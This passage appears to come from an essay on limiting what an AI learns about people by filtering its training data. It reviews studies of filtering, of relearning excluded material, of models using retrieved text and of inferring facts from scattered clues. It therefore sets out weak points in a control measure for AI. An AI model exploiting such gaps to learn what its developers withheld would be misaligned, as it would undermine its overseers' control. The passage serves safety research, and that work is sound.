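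Hiding them worked better. The largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold, because useful medical phrases also appear in documents about other things. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering by word made them slightly worse at biology, but not noticeably worse at more distant subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models, at least over the range tested.

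O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered potentially dangerous biology from the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. *DETER* (2026) describes a way to strengthen this resistance by training a model against the unwanted text as well as filtering it. So far the method has worked in models of up to about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the test subject. It would be an odd choice for a restricted AI, because the developers would have to train the model on data about people in order to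 suppress that knowledge.

A simpler weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model. A restricted AI could therefore look up human behaviour with a search engine, or read about it in whole papers that users pasted in. Developers would have to control what the system reads for as long as it is in use.

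The evidence from models trained on biological sequences instead of text is mixed. Evo 2, a 2025 model, was trained on DNA from across the tree of life, but not on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It predicted the sequences of those viruses poorly. Later that year, however, James Black and colleagues found that further training on a limited set of sequences restored some of the missing ability. Boyi Wei and colleagues found that the internal activity of such models sometimes already contained information relevant to the excluded material, presumably learned from related sequences. A model may still learn about an excluded category if much of that category's structure also appears in the remaining data.

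### From dangerous facts to knowledge of people

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as the details of a laboratory technique. It seems to work much less well for broad tendencies such as writing toxic text, which other researchers have tried to remove in the same way. Knowledge of people has features of both. The average value of the loss-aversion parameter λ is a precise fact that a filter could catch, but people's dislike of losses also shows in advertisements, insurance policies and novels, even when they don't mention it.

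If a developer starts with 500 billion tokens of web text, half of which reveal something about how people think or choose, a filter that catches 99 per cent of that half would still leave 2.5 billion tokens about people. That is nearly twice as many as the small neuroscience model needed to match the experts. The filtering experiments aimed at much smaller targets. Models can also learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages.

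Starting with no training data and adding only approved measurements would be safer. The fourth premise would be much easier to defend, but the developer would give up the general text that makes language models so capable. A developer can choose a web-trained model that is good at science but very hard to keep from learning about people, or tools trained on measurements that learn little about people but can't run a research programme. No experiment so far has found a system that avoids this trade-off.

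Even an AI trained only on approved data could combine clues from it to infer facts that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in language models. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 documents, each giving a slightly inaccurate distance between "City 50337" and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often identify the city as Paris and answer questions about the food there, without being shown the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In another task, models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses. These abilities were unreliable, particularly for complicated facts, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable than either.

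The Paris result depended on the model's original training on text. Distances can fix a point on the globe, but that training had taught the model that Paris is there and what people eat in it. A system trained only on measurements of cells would have no such knowledge to connect its clues to. It might infer that something had selected the molecules in its data, as Blevins and Quigley's program did, without being able to infer anything about mortgages or elections.

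The coin result is more worrying because it required only outcomes. If thousands of documents about a drug each mention in passing whether one patient chose to keep taking it, a model could learn how often people stop, and perhaps which side effects make them stop. A filter that judges each document separately could approve them all, since a single patient's decision reveals very little. Before training the system they intend to use, developers would need to test the whole collection by checking how much it helps a small model predict people. A larger system might still find patterns that the small one missed.
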